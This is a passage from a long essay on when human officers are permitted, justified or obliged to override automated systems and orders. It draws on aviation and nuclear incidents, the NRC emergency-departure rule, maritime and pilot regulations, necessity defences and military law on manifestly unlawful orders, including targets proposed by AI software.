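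The pilots could stay level by holding the sidestick back continuously. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that they contacted the airline's maintenance department at 08:11. A technician suggested switching off unit 3 of the three that process air data, but this did not help. At 08:52 he sent a message that sensors 1 and 2 might be stuck. According to the BFU, he had looked at the sensor values, and he warned that switching off units 1 and 2 would put the aircraft into "alternate law", a mode with fewer automatic protections. He then suggested that switching off unit 2 might be enough, and the crew did so at 08:59. The nose-down command stopped, the autopilot worked again, and they landed in Munich at 09:49.

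The three groups differed most in whether they could explain why the machine had acted. The shuttle controllers thought a sensor was failing, and the Lufthansa technician thought two were frozen. Each explanation fit the machine's behaviour and was supported by evidence. The operators at Three Mile Island had a reason to think there was too much water, but no good explanation for the low pressure that had started the pumps. If they had asked what the pumps were responding to, they might have found the leak.

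An officer can be right to override a machine without being able to explain what it did. Petrov, for example, did not know that sunlight had probably caused his alarm. But an officer who cannot explain the machine's action has a reason to look for more evidence if there is time. The Lufthansa crew had time because they had found a way to hold the aircraft level.

Being able to reverse an override helps little if nobody looks for signs that it was a mistake. The operators at Three Mile Island also had time to reverse theirs. For more than an hour and a half, they could probably still have saved the core by restoring the flow.

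### Why famous cases mislead

Nobody can use cases like these to estimate how often overrides succeed, because journalists and investigators chose them for their outcomes. Suppose that out of 1,000 overrides, 50 prevent an accident, 50 cause one and 900 make no difference. Newspapers cover 20 of the prevented accidents, investigators write reports on all 50 accidents that overrides caused, and neither covers the other 900 overrides. People who read only the newspapers or only the accident reports will think that overrides nearly always work or nearly always fail, depending on which one they read.

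A rescue is also harder to confirm than an accident. Investigators can examine a melted reactor core, but they must infer what would have happened if Challenger's controllers had done nothing. Officers who override successfully may not report it, especially if they broke a rule. The experienced train operators in Washington who secretly drove manually do not appear in accident statistics.

Experiments avoid this selection but lack real danger. Robinette and colleagues' volunteers, mostly students, may have assumed that a university would not let them be hurt in a fire. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task does not resemble real military procedures and was not especially stressful, and they call for studies of trained soldiers, police and medical staff. It is unclear how real danger would change the results, because fear might make people rely more on a machine, while training might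 make them quicker to question it.

The field studies examined decisions with real consequences, but not emergencies. A hotline worker can read a file before deciding, while a pilot may have five seconds. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people are more likely to over-rely on machines when tasks are complex or time is short, so officers in emergencies may catch fewer faults than the hotline staff did.

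### Conditions that favour a correct override

The evidence best supports overrides based on a specific fact that the machine has missed or misread. The hotline staff had such facts when they could compare the score with the file. The fact must also bear strongly on the outcome. The weaker bail judges had plenty of extra information, but most of it should have influenced them only slightly.

An officer's evidence is more useful if it does not come from the same source as the machine's error. The Lufthansa crew would have learned nothing from checking the same frozen sensor again. The operators at Three Mile Island had independent readings but dismissed the ones that contradicted them. An officer therefore needs to look for evidence against her own view as well as against the machine's. She can test her view by saying beforehand what should happen if she is right. If the pumps at Three Mile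 Island had been overfilling the system, cutting them back should not have left the pressure too low.

Knowing how the machine works appears to help as well. The Lufthansa technician knew which units fed the flight computers, and Howard knew how a failing sensor behaved. These are only two cases, both successful, so they do not show how often experts are wrong. General experience is a poor substitute for this knowledge. The bail judges who beat the algorithm had about as many years of experience as judges as those who did not, and were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

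Practice at doing the job without the machine may matter more. The hotline staff had all learned to assess families from raw records, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the program arrived would do as well. They are also unsure whether displaying the data behind each score would have helped staff spot the false zeros or led them to trust the display and stop opening the files. If catching mistakes depends on experience without the machine, an organisation could gradually lose that ability as experienced staff retire, and might not notice until the machine failed.

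## Permission, justification and excuse

An officer can have good evidence that a machine is wrong and still break a rule by overriding it. If the rules allowed the override in advance, she had permission. If they forbade it but it was the right thing to do, she had a justification. If the override was wrong but blaming her would be unfair, she had an excuse.

People often confuse justification with excuse because both can spare an officer from punishment. The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished them in *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone who justifies an act accepts responsibility for it but denies that it was bad, while someone who offers an excuse admits that the act was bad but denies full responsibility for it.

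### One rescue, judged three ways

Suppose a mine's computer locks the lift because a sensor in the shaft has detected methane, which a spark from the machinery could ignite. Six miners are waiting at the bottom, and smoke from a burning conveyor belt is drifting towards them. Ana, the lift operator, releases the lock with a key and brings all six up alive.

The mine's rules let the lift operator release the lock if people below are in immediate danger and a second sensor shows no gas. Both conditions are met, so Ana's override is permitted and she needs no forgiveness. An inquiry only has to check the two conditions. If its members think the conditions are too lax, their complaint is against the managers who wrote them.

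*Forbidden but justified.* The readings are the same, but the rules allow only the mine manager to release the lock, and he is not answering his phone. The inquiry now has to decide whether rescuing six people from smoke was worth the remaining risk of an explosion, a question that a permission would have settled in advance. Ana has to defend her judgment that it was, and she may lose her job if the inquiry disagrees. If it agrees, its finding also implies that any operator with the same readings should do what she did, and that a colleague who helped her was right to help. The managers may still keep the rule, for the reasons Alexander gives, though they would be wise to name a deputy who can release the lock when the manager can't be reached.

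An override can be wrong but excusable. In this case the rule is the same, but the second sensor also shows methane, and the miners could walk to a refuge chamber with its own air supply. Ana overlooks both facts. She is in the sixteenth hour of a shift because the managers did not replace a sick colleague, and the miners are screaming down the phone. By luck there is no spark, and everybody survives. The override was wrong on the evidence available to her, but a fair inquiry might decline to blame someone so exhausted. That excuse would cover only Ana, so a rested operator could not rely on it, and a colleague who had seen the second reading should have stopped her. The inquiry may take her off the lift for retraining without punishing her, and it should ask who drew up the roster.

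Reasonable mistakes are harder to classify. Suppose the shaft was full of methane, but the second sensor showed no gas because a technician had miswired it that morning. There is still good reason to call Ana's override justified, because she could act only on the evidence she had, and investigators would want the next operator to override the system on the same readings. Some philosophers would instead call it wrong but excusable, because it endangered the miners.

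### The American nuclear clause

Before 1983, an American reactor operator in an unforeseen accident could face the same choice Ana faces when only the manager can release the lock. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did not then allow any departure from a plant's licence. Each licence includes technical specifications, which set operating limits and list what staff must do if equipment fails or a reading goes out of range. The specifications also prescribe settings for automatic safety systems, so an operator who stops one of those systems may break the licence.

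The NRC then added an emergency clause, paragraphs (x) and (y) of 10 CFR 50.54, *Conditions of licenses*. The clause allows a plant to take reasonable action that departs from its licence or technical specifications if four conditions are met.

The clause requires an emergency, but it does not define one or require a formal declaration. A separate paragraph on national security emergencies is much stricter, because it requires an Act of Congress or an order from the president.

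The action must be immediately needed to protect public health and safety. Saving the company's equipment or maintaining the electricity supply is not enough. The wording does not make clear whether the public includes the plant's own staff, which would matter to an operator trying to save two colleagues. The proposed rule attached to *Staff Requirements* (Chilk, 1982), a memo by the Commission's secretary, also requires the need to be too urgent for the NRC to amend the licence.

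The operator may depart from the licence only if no action within it that would give "adequate or equivalent protection" is immediately apparent. If a permitted action would protect the public adequately, she must take it, even if a forbidden one would work slightly better. But she does not have to prove that no permitted action existed. If an engineer finds one a week later by searching the manuals, it was not immediately apparent during the accident.

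Finally, a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand. NRC's *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), draft guidance for plants, explains that the senior operator is the lowest-ranking person who may approve it, and that the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available. They need not hold an operator's licence or get the agreement of anyone who does, so an emergency director who has never operated a reactor could refuse a departure that the senior operator wants.

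The clause gives permission to the licensee, the company that holds the licence. An operator who acts without the required approval does not have that permission, even if she meets every other condition, though she may still have a justification.

### What the commissioners disagreed about

The commissioners approved the proposal for publication on 15 July 1982 with almost no spoken debate, though their disagreements are in the written record. According to the transcript, NRC's *Affirmation/Discussion Session* (1982), the meeting lasted 20 minutes and covered six items. The chairman, Nunzio Palladino, asked whether he had a copy of a colleague's comments on the rule and added, "Maybe I agree with them, too."

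They agreed on why a clause was necessary. Technical specifications are based on the accidents that engineers analysed when they licensed the plant, and a real accident may unfold differently. The proposal gave the example of accumulators, tanks meant to inject water into a reactor that is losing it. Operators might need to shut off the tanks to keep the nitrogen inside them out of the core, but before Three Mile Island nobody had foreseen doing this while the reactor was still at substantial pressure, so the specifications prohibited it. The Commission also thought that companies were understandably reluctant to violate their licences, even to protect the public.

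An NRC review group had recommended that the most senior plant and NRC staff available should both agree to any departure from the licence. According to Chilk, the Commission did not require the NRC's agreement because there would be no time to obtain it and because it would amount to amending the licence by an improper procedure. The Commission also reasoned that requiring agreement would shift the burden of safety from the company to the regulator, possibly to an NRC employee on site who was not qualified to judge the action.

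Commissioner Victor Gilinsky wanted a senior operator to make the decision because he understood that ordinary reactor operators were not trained or tested on both the basis and the importance of the technical specifications. The draft only required a reactor operator to get a senior operator's agreement before acting, and did not mention departures by anyone else. The final wording covers every departure by the plant, whoever makes it. Gilinsky's argument fits poorly with the 2008 guidance, since an unlicensed superior may know less about the specifications than a reactor operator.

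Commissioners James Asselstine and John Ahearne, later joined by Palladino, complained that the proposal gave plants too little guidance on when they could depart from the rules. The proposal also lacked standards for deciding whom to penalise afterwards. In the notice, the NRC promised only to review each departure carefully and to take no enforcement action unless the plant had acted unreasonably in all the circumstances. This test is generous, but an operator cannot know in advance how a reviewer will apply it.

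### The petition to abolish it

Charles Young, a former electricity company employee with experience in the Atomic Energy Commission and the US Navy, petitioned the NRC in 1988 to remove the clause. He argued that the technical specifications require emergency cooling to run for as long as the danger lasts, and that three official investigations had found that leaving it on would have prevented or greatly reduced the damage at Three Mile Island. In one of them, a Senate subcommittee blamed the inappropriate overriding of automatic safety equipment. Young wanted the chief executive of each company to direct staff to follow the licence, even in emergencies.

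Taylor (1990), the NRC's executive director for operations, recommended rejecting the petition in *Denial of Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-50) Requesting Rescission of 10 CFR 50.54*. He repeats the accumulator example and adds others. Several pieces of equipment may fail together, leaving the plant with conflicting emergency procedures. A routine test may fall due during an accident and distract the crew or take needed equipment out of service.

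All seven letters from the public opposed Young. Most of the writers pointed out that operators in an accident follow emergency procedures approved by the NRC, which already include departures from the technical specifications, such as blocking a harmful automatic response or taking manual control. By their account, planners have already permitted most overrides in detail, and the clause covers only those they did not foresee. A law firm writing for five electricity companies added that the clause did not exist at the time of Three Mile Island. That is true, but it does not answer Young's worry that the clause would make a similar accident more likely.

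The clause, correctly applied, would not have allowed the operators at Three Mile Island to cut the flow of cooling water, because leaving the pumps running was an obvious, permitted action that would have protected the core. But the operators misunderstood what was happening, and a crew with the same false belief could persuade itself that all the conditions were met. A senior operator who shared the belief would approve. Young was right that the conditions give little protection against a shared mistake, but his remedy would have left operators with no lawful way to protect the public when the specifications were wrong.

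### Plants that rely less on people

The NRC (2026) brought a new set of licensing rules for nuclear plants into force on 29 April 2026. Section 53.740(h) of those rules sets the same test for departing from a licence, but eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements* (2026) gives a longer list of people who may approve a departure. At some plants, the approver is a generally licensed reactor operator instead of a senior operator. A general licence covers everybody who meets its conditions, so the NRC does not license these operators individually.

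These operators work at plants that Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes as having "no reliance on humans to implement core safety functions". There is still reason to keep an emergency clause for them, because designers can fail to foresee an accident at a new type of plant as easily as at an old one, and have less experience to draw on. The harder problem is whether an operator who seldom has to act will understand the plant well enough to recognise such an accident.

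Under the same section of the rules, a plant that adjusts its output to follow demand for electricity must have an operator, an automated control system or an automatic protection system that can refuse a demand that would make the reactor unsafe. An operator who overrides an automated refusal in order to keep a city's lights on would have to meet the conditions of the emergency clause if the override broke the terms of the licence.

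The wording of all these clauses may change again, because the NRC is reviewing its regulations wholesale under an executive order.

### Pilots and ships' masters

Taylor notes that the NRC's commissioners had two older rules in mind when they made their own. One is 14 CFR 91.3, the American rule for pilots. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot in command may deviate from any of the general flight rules as far as the emergency requires. She must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration asks for one.

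A pilot therefore needs nobody's approval to deviate from a rule in an emergency, which makes sense when she may have only seconds to act. The rule does not mention permitted alternatives, but it limits how far she may deviate, which has a similar effect. If she could have met the emergency without breaking a rule, the deviation was not required.

The other model is Rule 2(b) of the international collision regulations, which govern how ships pass each other. It requires sailors, when interpreting and following the regulations, to take account of special circumstances that may make a departure necessary to avoid immediate danger. It is more an instruction about how to read the regulations than a permission to break them. A master who turns the wrong way to avoid an oncoming ship, because the prescribed turn would put her own ship on the rocks, can say that she complied with the regulations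 as a whole. The rule may also count against a master who collided with another ship because she followed the other rules, so it is relevant to whether disobedience can be a duty.

Regulation V/34-1 of SOLAS, the main international treaty on safety at sea, forbids anyone, including the ship's owner, charterer and operating company, from preventing or restricting a decision that, in the master's professional judgement, is necessary for safety of life at sea and protection of the marine environment. It does not require an emergency. It mainly constrains the controlling authority. If a company tells a master never to switch off the collision-avoidance computer, and she judges that lives depend on switching it off, the company has no right to hold her to the instruction.

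| Rule | Who decides | Test | What must be reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.54(x) and (y) | The plant, with prior approval from at least a licensed senior operator | Emergency; action immediately needed to protect the public; no adequate permitted action immediately apparent | Immediate notice to the NRC, under linked rules |
| 10 CFR 53.740(h) | The plant, with prior approval from a senior or generally licensed operator | The same | Nothing stated in this paragraph |
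| 14 CFR 91.3 | The pilot in command | In-flight emergency requiring immediate action; deviation only as far as required | A written report if the regulator asks |
| Collision regulations, Rule 2(b) | Nobody named; in practice, whoever is in charge of navigation | Departure necessary to avoid immediate danger | Nothing stated in this rule |
| SOLAS V/34-1 | The master | The master's professional judgement that the decision is necessary for safety and the environment | Nothing stated in this regulation |

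The rules give the most freedom to the people who are least able to consult anyone. A pilot or ship's master may be out of contact, while a reactor has a control room, several qualified people and usually a few minutes to spare. The nuclear clause is therefore the strictest, and its requirements include a second person's approval and prompt notice to the regulator.

### When no clause applies

If there is no emergency clause, an officer who breaks the law may still have the general legal defence of necessity. One influential version is § 3.02 of the Model Penal Code, a template for criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It justifies conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid a harm to herself or somebody else, on three conditions. The harm she avoids must be greater than the harm the law was meant to prevent. The law must not already contain an exception or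 defence for the specific situation. Finally, lawmakers must not have plainly intended to rule the justification out.

The officer's own belief is enough to establish that the act was necessary, but a court decides which harm was greater. If the law required Ana's lock, she could be honestly mistaken about the gas and still have the defence, but a sincere belief that saving the company's machinery was worth six lives would not give it to her.

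Under the Code, if Ana was negligent in creating the emergency or in judging that she had to act, she also cannot use the defence against a charge that requires only negligence. An exhausted operator who never looked at the second sensor could lose the defence this way. New York's version is stricter because it requires that the injury be imminent and that the situation arose through no fault of the person's own.

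Adding an emergency clause to a law can leave some officers worse off. If the clause covers the specific situation, an officer who narrowly fails its conditions may be unable to claim necessity as a defence, because lawmakers have already decided what to allow in that situation. The Code's version of necessity is also a defence only against criminal charges, so a hospital may still dismiss a nurse whom a court has acquitted.

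John Locke gave rulers a broader power in the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He defines prerogative as the power to act at one's discretion for the public good, without the law's direction and sometimes against it. His reasons resemble the NRC's. Lawmakers cannot foresee everything, they may be too slow to act, and strict obedience can do harm. For example, someone may have to pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading to the next.

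An officer cannot claim prerogative merely because Locke's reasons for it apply to her. Locke gives it to an executive that governs, while an officer holds a limited post under superiors. But courts, inquiries and regulators can judge an officer, whereas Locke thought no judge on earth could settle a dispute between a people and a ruler who abused prerogative. Locke also warned that good rulers create a danger, because worse successors treat their exceptions as precedents. Similarly, if three skilled operators break a rule and save lives, a fourth may break it because everybody does.

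In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), an article about governments facing violent crises, the legal scholar Oren Gross proposes that officials who believe they must break the law to protect the public should do so openly, admit that it was illegal, and leave the public to approve or condemn them afterwards. Approval might come as a pardon, a jury's acquittal or a law that protects them from liability, and condemnation as prosecution or the loss of office. The law stays the same, so one emergency does not loosen it for the next. Officials also have a reason to hesitate, because they cannot count on approval.

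For an officer, this would mean leaving the prohibition in place, expecting her to report the override at once, and letting an inquiry decide. This approach depends entirely on openness, so it doesn't support a hidden override. The NRC also requires plants to report promptly and reviews what they did. But a plant that met the conditions broke no rule, while Gross's official has broken the law even if everyone later approves of what he did.

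The difference between permission in advance and forgiveness afterwards matters most to timid officers. The radio controller at Shady Grove feared for his job, and the chance that he might be forgiven later would probably not have persuaded him to act. Public approval is also unreliable. A successful override prevents the accident that would have shown it was needed, and the public may forgive an official too easily if the people he harmed were few or unpopular. Gross's proposal is most useful for acts that nobody could sensibly permit in advance. For foreseeable emergencies, a written clause gives the officer more help, and an inquiry can apply it more fairly.

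### An argument for a justified override

These rules share enough to support a general argument. It applies to an officer who has no written permission, and it has six premises:

1. The order is likely enough, and the danger grave enough, that obeying may soon kill or severely injure somebody before the people entitled to change the order can consider it.
2. The officer's evidence makes the chance that the order is wrong high enough for the losses at stake.
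3. She can find no permitted action in time that would give adequate protection.
4. She departs from the order no further, and for no longer, than she needs to.
5. She understands the equipment well enough to judge what her act will do.
6. Her act does not defeat what other people are doing in reliance on the order.

If all six premises are true, she is justified in overriding the order, because the usual reasons for obeying it are no longer decisive. She has evidence against the claim that the machine knows better, and the last premise is there to protect people who depend on a shared plan. The controlling authority's right to decide still counts, but the authority chose the machine to keep people safe and cannot consider this case in time. The argument does not apply if the authority has heard the facts and refused permission.

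Each premise can be challenged. A critic may ask why the harm has to be imminent, since a slow leak can kill as many people as an explosion, and the Model Penal Code does not mention imminence. The best answer is that urgency matters because it leaves no time for other remedies. If managers have months to act on a danger and ignore it, the officer has a serious complaint, but she also has time to take it to a regulator.

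The demand for good evidence is the weakest point, because the officer judges her own evidence. The crew at Three Mile Island would have said that theirs was good. An outsider can reduce the problem by requiring evidence she can point to, such as a reading from an independent instrument, but no wording of the requirement will alert an officer who misreads the instrument. The demand is more useful to an inquiry than to a confused officer.

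A requirement that the operator saw no permitted alternative can reward ignorance. If one operator knows a safe procedure that would work and another has forgotten it, only the second can truthfully say she saw no alternative. An inquiry should instead ask what a competent operator would have seen in the time available. An operator who fell short of that standard because nobody trained her may have an excuse.

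An officer who looks for the smallest departure may choose one that fails. Suppose ten people are in danger. Opening one valve has a 60% chance of saving them all and harms nobody. Opening two has a 95% chance but will kill a worker beside the second valve. On average, four people die if she opens one valve and 1.5 die if she opens both. If she must choose at once, the smaller departure is not sufficient by that measure, although many people would object to killing the worker for reasons the average leaves out. If she has time to open one valve and see whether it works before opening the other, she should do that.

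How much a person must understand before overriding an automated order depends on the act. Almost anybody can know enough to press a platform's emergency stop, but shutting off a reactor's cooling takes knowledge that very few people have. A fixed standard of competence, such as ten years in the job, would exclude the junior people who may be first to notice a danger. The operator of T-111 had about two months' experience, and he should have been able to stop his train.

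The premise about coordination is the hardest to satisfy because an officer often cannot know who is relying on her. Read strictly, it would forbid nearly every override, since somebody usually expects her to follow the rules. It should cover only orders that are coordinated with each other, as the two collision-avoidance orders at Überlingen were. An officer who refuses such an order should immediately tell the people who received the others.

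Together, the premises are enough to justify an override, but not all of them are necessary. A pilot may have to break a coordinated manoeuvre to avoid flying into a mountain, because the crash would be certain and a collision with the other aircraft is only possible. An untrained passenger may be right to grab the controls when everybody qualified is unconscious. In such cases the person acting has to count the extra danger among the losses, and needs correspondingly stronger reasons.

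### Whether written permission invites abuse

A company might misuse an emergency clause by treating it as everyday permission. Young alleged in his petition that a lawyer for Commonwealth Edison, an electricity company in Chicago, had cited the clause before a state commission as authority for a policy. The policy let operators turn off water from a safety system in an emergency before the system had finished its job. If Young described the policy correctly, managers had used a clause meant for unforeseen events to justify a decision they made in advance. A standing policy should go through the regulator like any other procedure.

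The allegation is limited evidence because it came from an opponent of the policy, and operators do sometimes need to reduce the flow of emergency water once a plant is stable. We also can't tell from one company's legal argument how often plants misused the clause. The companies that defended the clause had an interest in keeping the freedom it gave them. A count of how often plants have invoked it, and how often the NRC found that they had no good reason, would be much better evidence than either side offered.

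Companies are also less tempted to stretch an emergency clause if they have another way to deal with awkward rules. NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2019) describes one for cases the clause does not cover. For example, the technical specifications may require a plant to shut down because a repair has overrun its deadline. Changing a reactor's power can create risk, so the shutdown may not improve safety. If there is no time to amend the licence, the company can ask the NRC not to enforce the requirement for a short period. It must show that the delay will not increase overall risk, and still make its normal reports.

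Having no emergency clause does not prevent abuse either. Despite a ban on manual driving, some experienced train operators in Washington drove manually in secret, while a new operator obeyed the ban and died. Such a ban deters cautious operators more than bold ones and gives both a reason to keep quiet. The NRC's clause at least involves a second person before anyone acts and the regulator soon afterwards.

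A senior operator's approval and a prompt report to the regulator are probably more useful than a stricter definition of an emergency. The senior operator can ask what the officer may have missed, and the report lets the regulator notice if the same plant keeps having emergencies. Approval fails as a check if the senior operator signs without asking questions, and reporting fails if the regulator never follows up. The commissioners' 1982 complaint is also relevant. If the NRC published its reasons each time it reviewed a departure, operators would gradually learn what it considered reasonable.

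## When disobedience is a duty

When an override is justified, the officer does no wrong by acting, but she is not always obliged to act. Ana, the mine's lift operator, probably had a duty to release the lock, since six people were in smoke and she only had to turn a key. If she could have reached the lock only by crossing a burning passage, going would still have been justified, but nobody could fairly have blamed her for staying back.

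Under Rule 17 of the international collision regulations, a permission to manoeuvre can become a duty. When two ships are on crossing courses, one must keep its course and speed while the other gives way. At this stage the other ship can still prevent a collision, and two ships manoeuvring at once may turn into each other. If the other ship is clearly not taking proper action, the first may manoeuvre. Once they are so close that the other ship cannot avoid a collision alone, the first must manoeuvre. A navigation computer that kept ordering the ship to hold course would not release its master from that duty.

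### The argument from the officer's post

Some officers have a duty to override because catching the machine's errors is their job. Suppose a hospital employs a pharmacist to check the doses that a prescribing program orders. The program orders ten times the normal dose of morphine for a child, and she approves it because the program is usually right. She has obeyed the program and failed at her job. The argument has four premises:

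1. The post exists partly so that a person can catch the machine's errors.
2. Other people rely on her to do so. The nurse who gives the morphine does not recalculate the dose.
3. A competent person in her post would recognise this error with the information and time available.
4. She can act on it at a cost that the post can fairly demand.

A cleaner who notices the dose on the screen should also speak up, because it takes almost no effort. But the hospital did not design its other checks to rely on him, so he is not failing to do his job if he stays silent.

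The argument covers only obvious errors, which Raz calls clear mistakes. An absurd dose is a clear mistake, but even a competent checker may miss a slightly wrong dose of a rare drug. The argument can also count against overriding an order. A pilot's job includes following collision-avoidance orders, because the crew of the other aircraft may be flying the matching manoeuvre.

The third premise fails if managers give the officer an impossible workload. Suppose the pharmacist receives 600 orders in an eight-hour shift and a proper check takes three minutes. She can check only 160. Nobody can blame her for missing an error among the other 440, but she has a duty to tell her managers that those orders are going out unchecked. If she signs for all 600, she leads the nurses to rely on checks she never made.

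### What the duty can cost

The fourth premise is the most disputed, because an override may cost an officer her career, her liberty or her life.

The radio controller at Shady Grove thought he would be risking his job by disobeying. If he had known the train was going to crash, keeping his job would have been a poor reason to let it crash. If the chance of a crash was one in 100, it is much less clear that he had to give up his livelihood. He could instead have asked the superintendent about that particular train, probably without any harm to himself.

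A soldier may go to prison for refusing an order. American courts-martial may infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful unless it is patently illegal, so a soldier who disobeys bears the risk that it was lawful. A prison term is a smaller loss than the deaths of a dozen civilians, so it cannot generally cancel a duty to refuse to kill them. But a soldier who only suspects that an order is wrong would probably be punished for refusing it and would have a small chance of saving anyone. She therefore needs stronger evidence to have a duty to refuse an order than to have a duty to question it.

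When disobeying could cost the officer his own life, his duty to disobey depends largely on whether obeying means failing to save people or killing them. Firefighters and soldiers accept some risk of death, but hospital pharmacists do not, and even a firefighter need not enter a building where he is certain to die. Killing innocent people to save oneself is much harder to defend than failing to save them.

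Dražen Erdemović, a Bosnian Croat in the Bosnian Serb army, helped to shoot prisoners from Srebrenica in July 1995. He said that he had objected, and that his commander had told him to join the prisoners if he felt sorry for them. He estimated that he killed about 70 people. In 1997 the appeal judges at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal held, by three votes to two, that duress could reduce his sentence but could not be a complete defence to killing innocent people. Antonio Cassese dissented, arguing that the law should not require a man to die when his death would save nobody.

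The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is closer to Cassese's view. It allows a defence of duress under threat of imminent death or serious injury, if the person's act is a necessary and reasonable response to the threat and he does not intend to cause greater harm than he seeks to avoid. It is debatable whether such a threat removes the duty to refuse or only excuses someone who fails to fulfil it. The second view seems better, because if a soldier refused despite the threat, we would still admire him for doing what he ought to do.

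### Manifestly unlawful orders

Military law has the most developed rules on when a subordinate must disobey. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, drew up principles from the Nuremberg trial of Nazi leaders. Under Principle IV, a person who acted on orders from a government or superior is still responsible under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him".

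Article 33 of the Rome Statute gives subordinates slightly more protection. A person who committed a crime under orders can escape responsibility only if all three of these conditions hold:

- He had a legal obligation to obey.
- He did not know that the order was unlawful.
- The order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence of superior orders matters mainly for war crimes. A subordinate who knew that an order was illegal cannot use the defence, even if the illegality was obscure. Nor can one who sincerely failed to recognise that an order was manifestly illegal.

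Both texts concern punishment afterwards. The International Committee of the Red Cross stated the duty itself in its 2005 study of customary law: every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

An Israeli military court gave the best-known description of an order that soldiers must disobey. On 29 October 1956, border police in the village of Kafr Qasim shot dead nearly fifty Arab citizens who were returning from work and did not know that a curfew had begun. The police commander had ordered his men to shoot anyone found outside. The court held that the illegality of such an order should fly over it like a black flag. The test in American military law is whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that the order was unlawful.

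Because the duty to disobey covers only "manifestly" unlawful orders, soldiers can refuse flagrant crimes without examining the legality of every order. But the duty does not cover unlawful orders that look ordinary, and a wrong target proposed by a machine will usually look like any other target.

### When the target comes from software

Suppose an AI system suggests that a building is an enemy command post, and a commander accepts the suggestion and orders a drone operator to strike it. The order is his, and the software doesn't add to his authority or reduce his responsibility. The operator sees the building on her screen but not the intercepted calls, old photographs or statistical patterns that the suggestion was based on.

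An order to shoot prisoners is criminal on its face, while an order to strike a building is lawful or unlawful depending on what is inside. So the operator's position depends on what she can see:

- *She sees children in the yard and no sign of the enemy.* If she reports this and the commander orders the strike anyway without giving any military reason, the order is very probably manifestly unlawful, and she must refuse.
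- *She sees an ordinary building.* She has no particular reason to doubt the order. It is not manifestly unlawful, even if the software has made a terrible mistake.
- *She remembers that the building became a clinic last month.* The software may have used an old map, or the enemy may have moved in since. She cannot tell, but she knows something that the commander may not, so she has to tell him before she fires.

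If the operator in the second case kills a family, Article 33 largely does not apply, because it deals with soldiers who did not know that an order was unlawful, and what she did not know was who was in the building. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if the person therefore lacked the intent or knowledge that the crime requires. A subordinate who cannot see the grounds for a target will therefore seldom be guilty of a war crime for hitting it. That does not settle whether she should have asked. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

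The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, requires that they be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. People who authorise, direct or operate such weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*), so the duty of care applies to operators as well as commanders. The directive does not specify what an operator should do if her commander cannot explain a target.

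The directive may not even cover her case. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, and software that only proposes targets to a commander does not fit that definition. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington research institute, argues that regulators should treat the whole software chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a legal analysis in Just Security, favours tightening the existing definitions because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

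The policy is also changing. It was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), but in June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a new version within 90 days. That month, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would accompany any revision that limited the human judgement of commanders and operators. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version.

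*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, covers targeting doctrine revised in April 2026. Humans initiate actions under current practice, but the doctrine describes future systems in which AI would initiate them and humans would monitor. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If the change happens, the argument from the officer's post will apply more strongly, because a monitor's whole job is to catch errors. But monitors will have less time to catch them, so the duty could become impossible to perform.

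International rules may not specifically require a human to verify targets selected by AI. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports, citing the Washington Post, that the two countries got such a requirement removed from draft United Nations rules. Existing law on precautions in attack would still apply, but an operator who wanted a target checked would have no specific rule to cite.

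### Whether subordinates know too little to refuse

One objection is that subordinates cannot judge most orders. The operator has one camera, while the commander may have informants, radio intercepts and a lawyer. A building that looks like a clinic to her may be a headquarters. Armies also depend on people acting together, and soldiers may die if each member of their unit waits to be convinced before acting. The operator may also misjudge an automated order because she trusts machines too much (automation bias) or too little (algorithm aversion).

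This is a good argument against refusing whenever one has doubts, but it assumes that somebody higher up knows more. A commander who adopts a machine's proposal may know only that the machine gave it a high score. The people who build these systems do not always know how others will supervise them. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office questioned ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

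The survey makes it unsafe for an operator to assume that somebody must have checked, but it does not establish that commanders are ignorant. It covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and the auditors did not ask commanders why they approved targets.

Her ignorance is in any case a better reason to ask than to obey. A subordinate who knows too little to refuse may still have four lesser duties:

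- *To query.* She reports the fact that troubles her and asks whether the commander knows it, for example, "That building was a clinic last month."
- *To ask for the basis.* She asks what supports the target besides the software's score, and how recent it is. The commander may have to keep his sources secret, but he can usually say whether a person has checked them.
- *To delay.* She holds fire while someone checks, and says openly that she is doing so. This is no use against an incoming missile, when a minute's delay may amount to a refusal.
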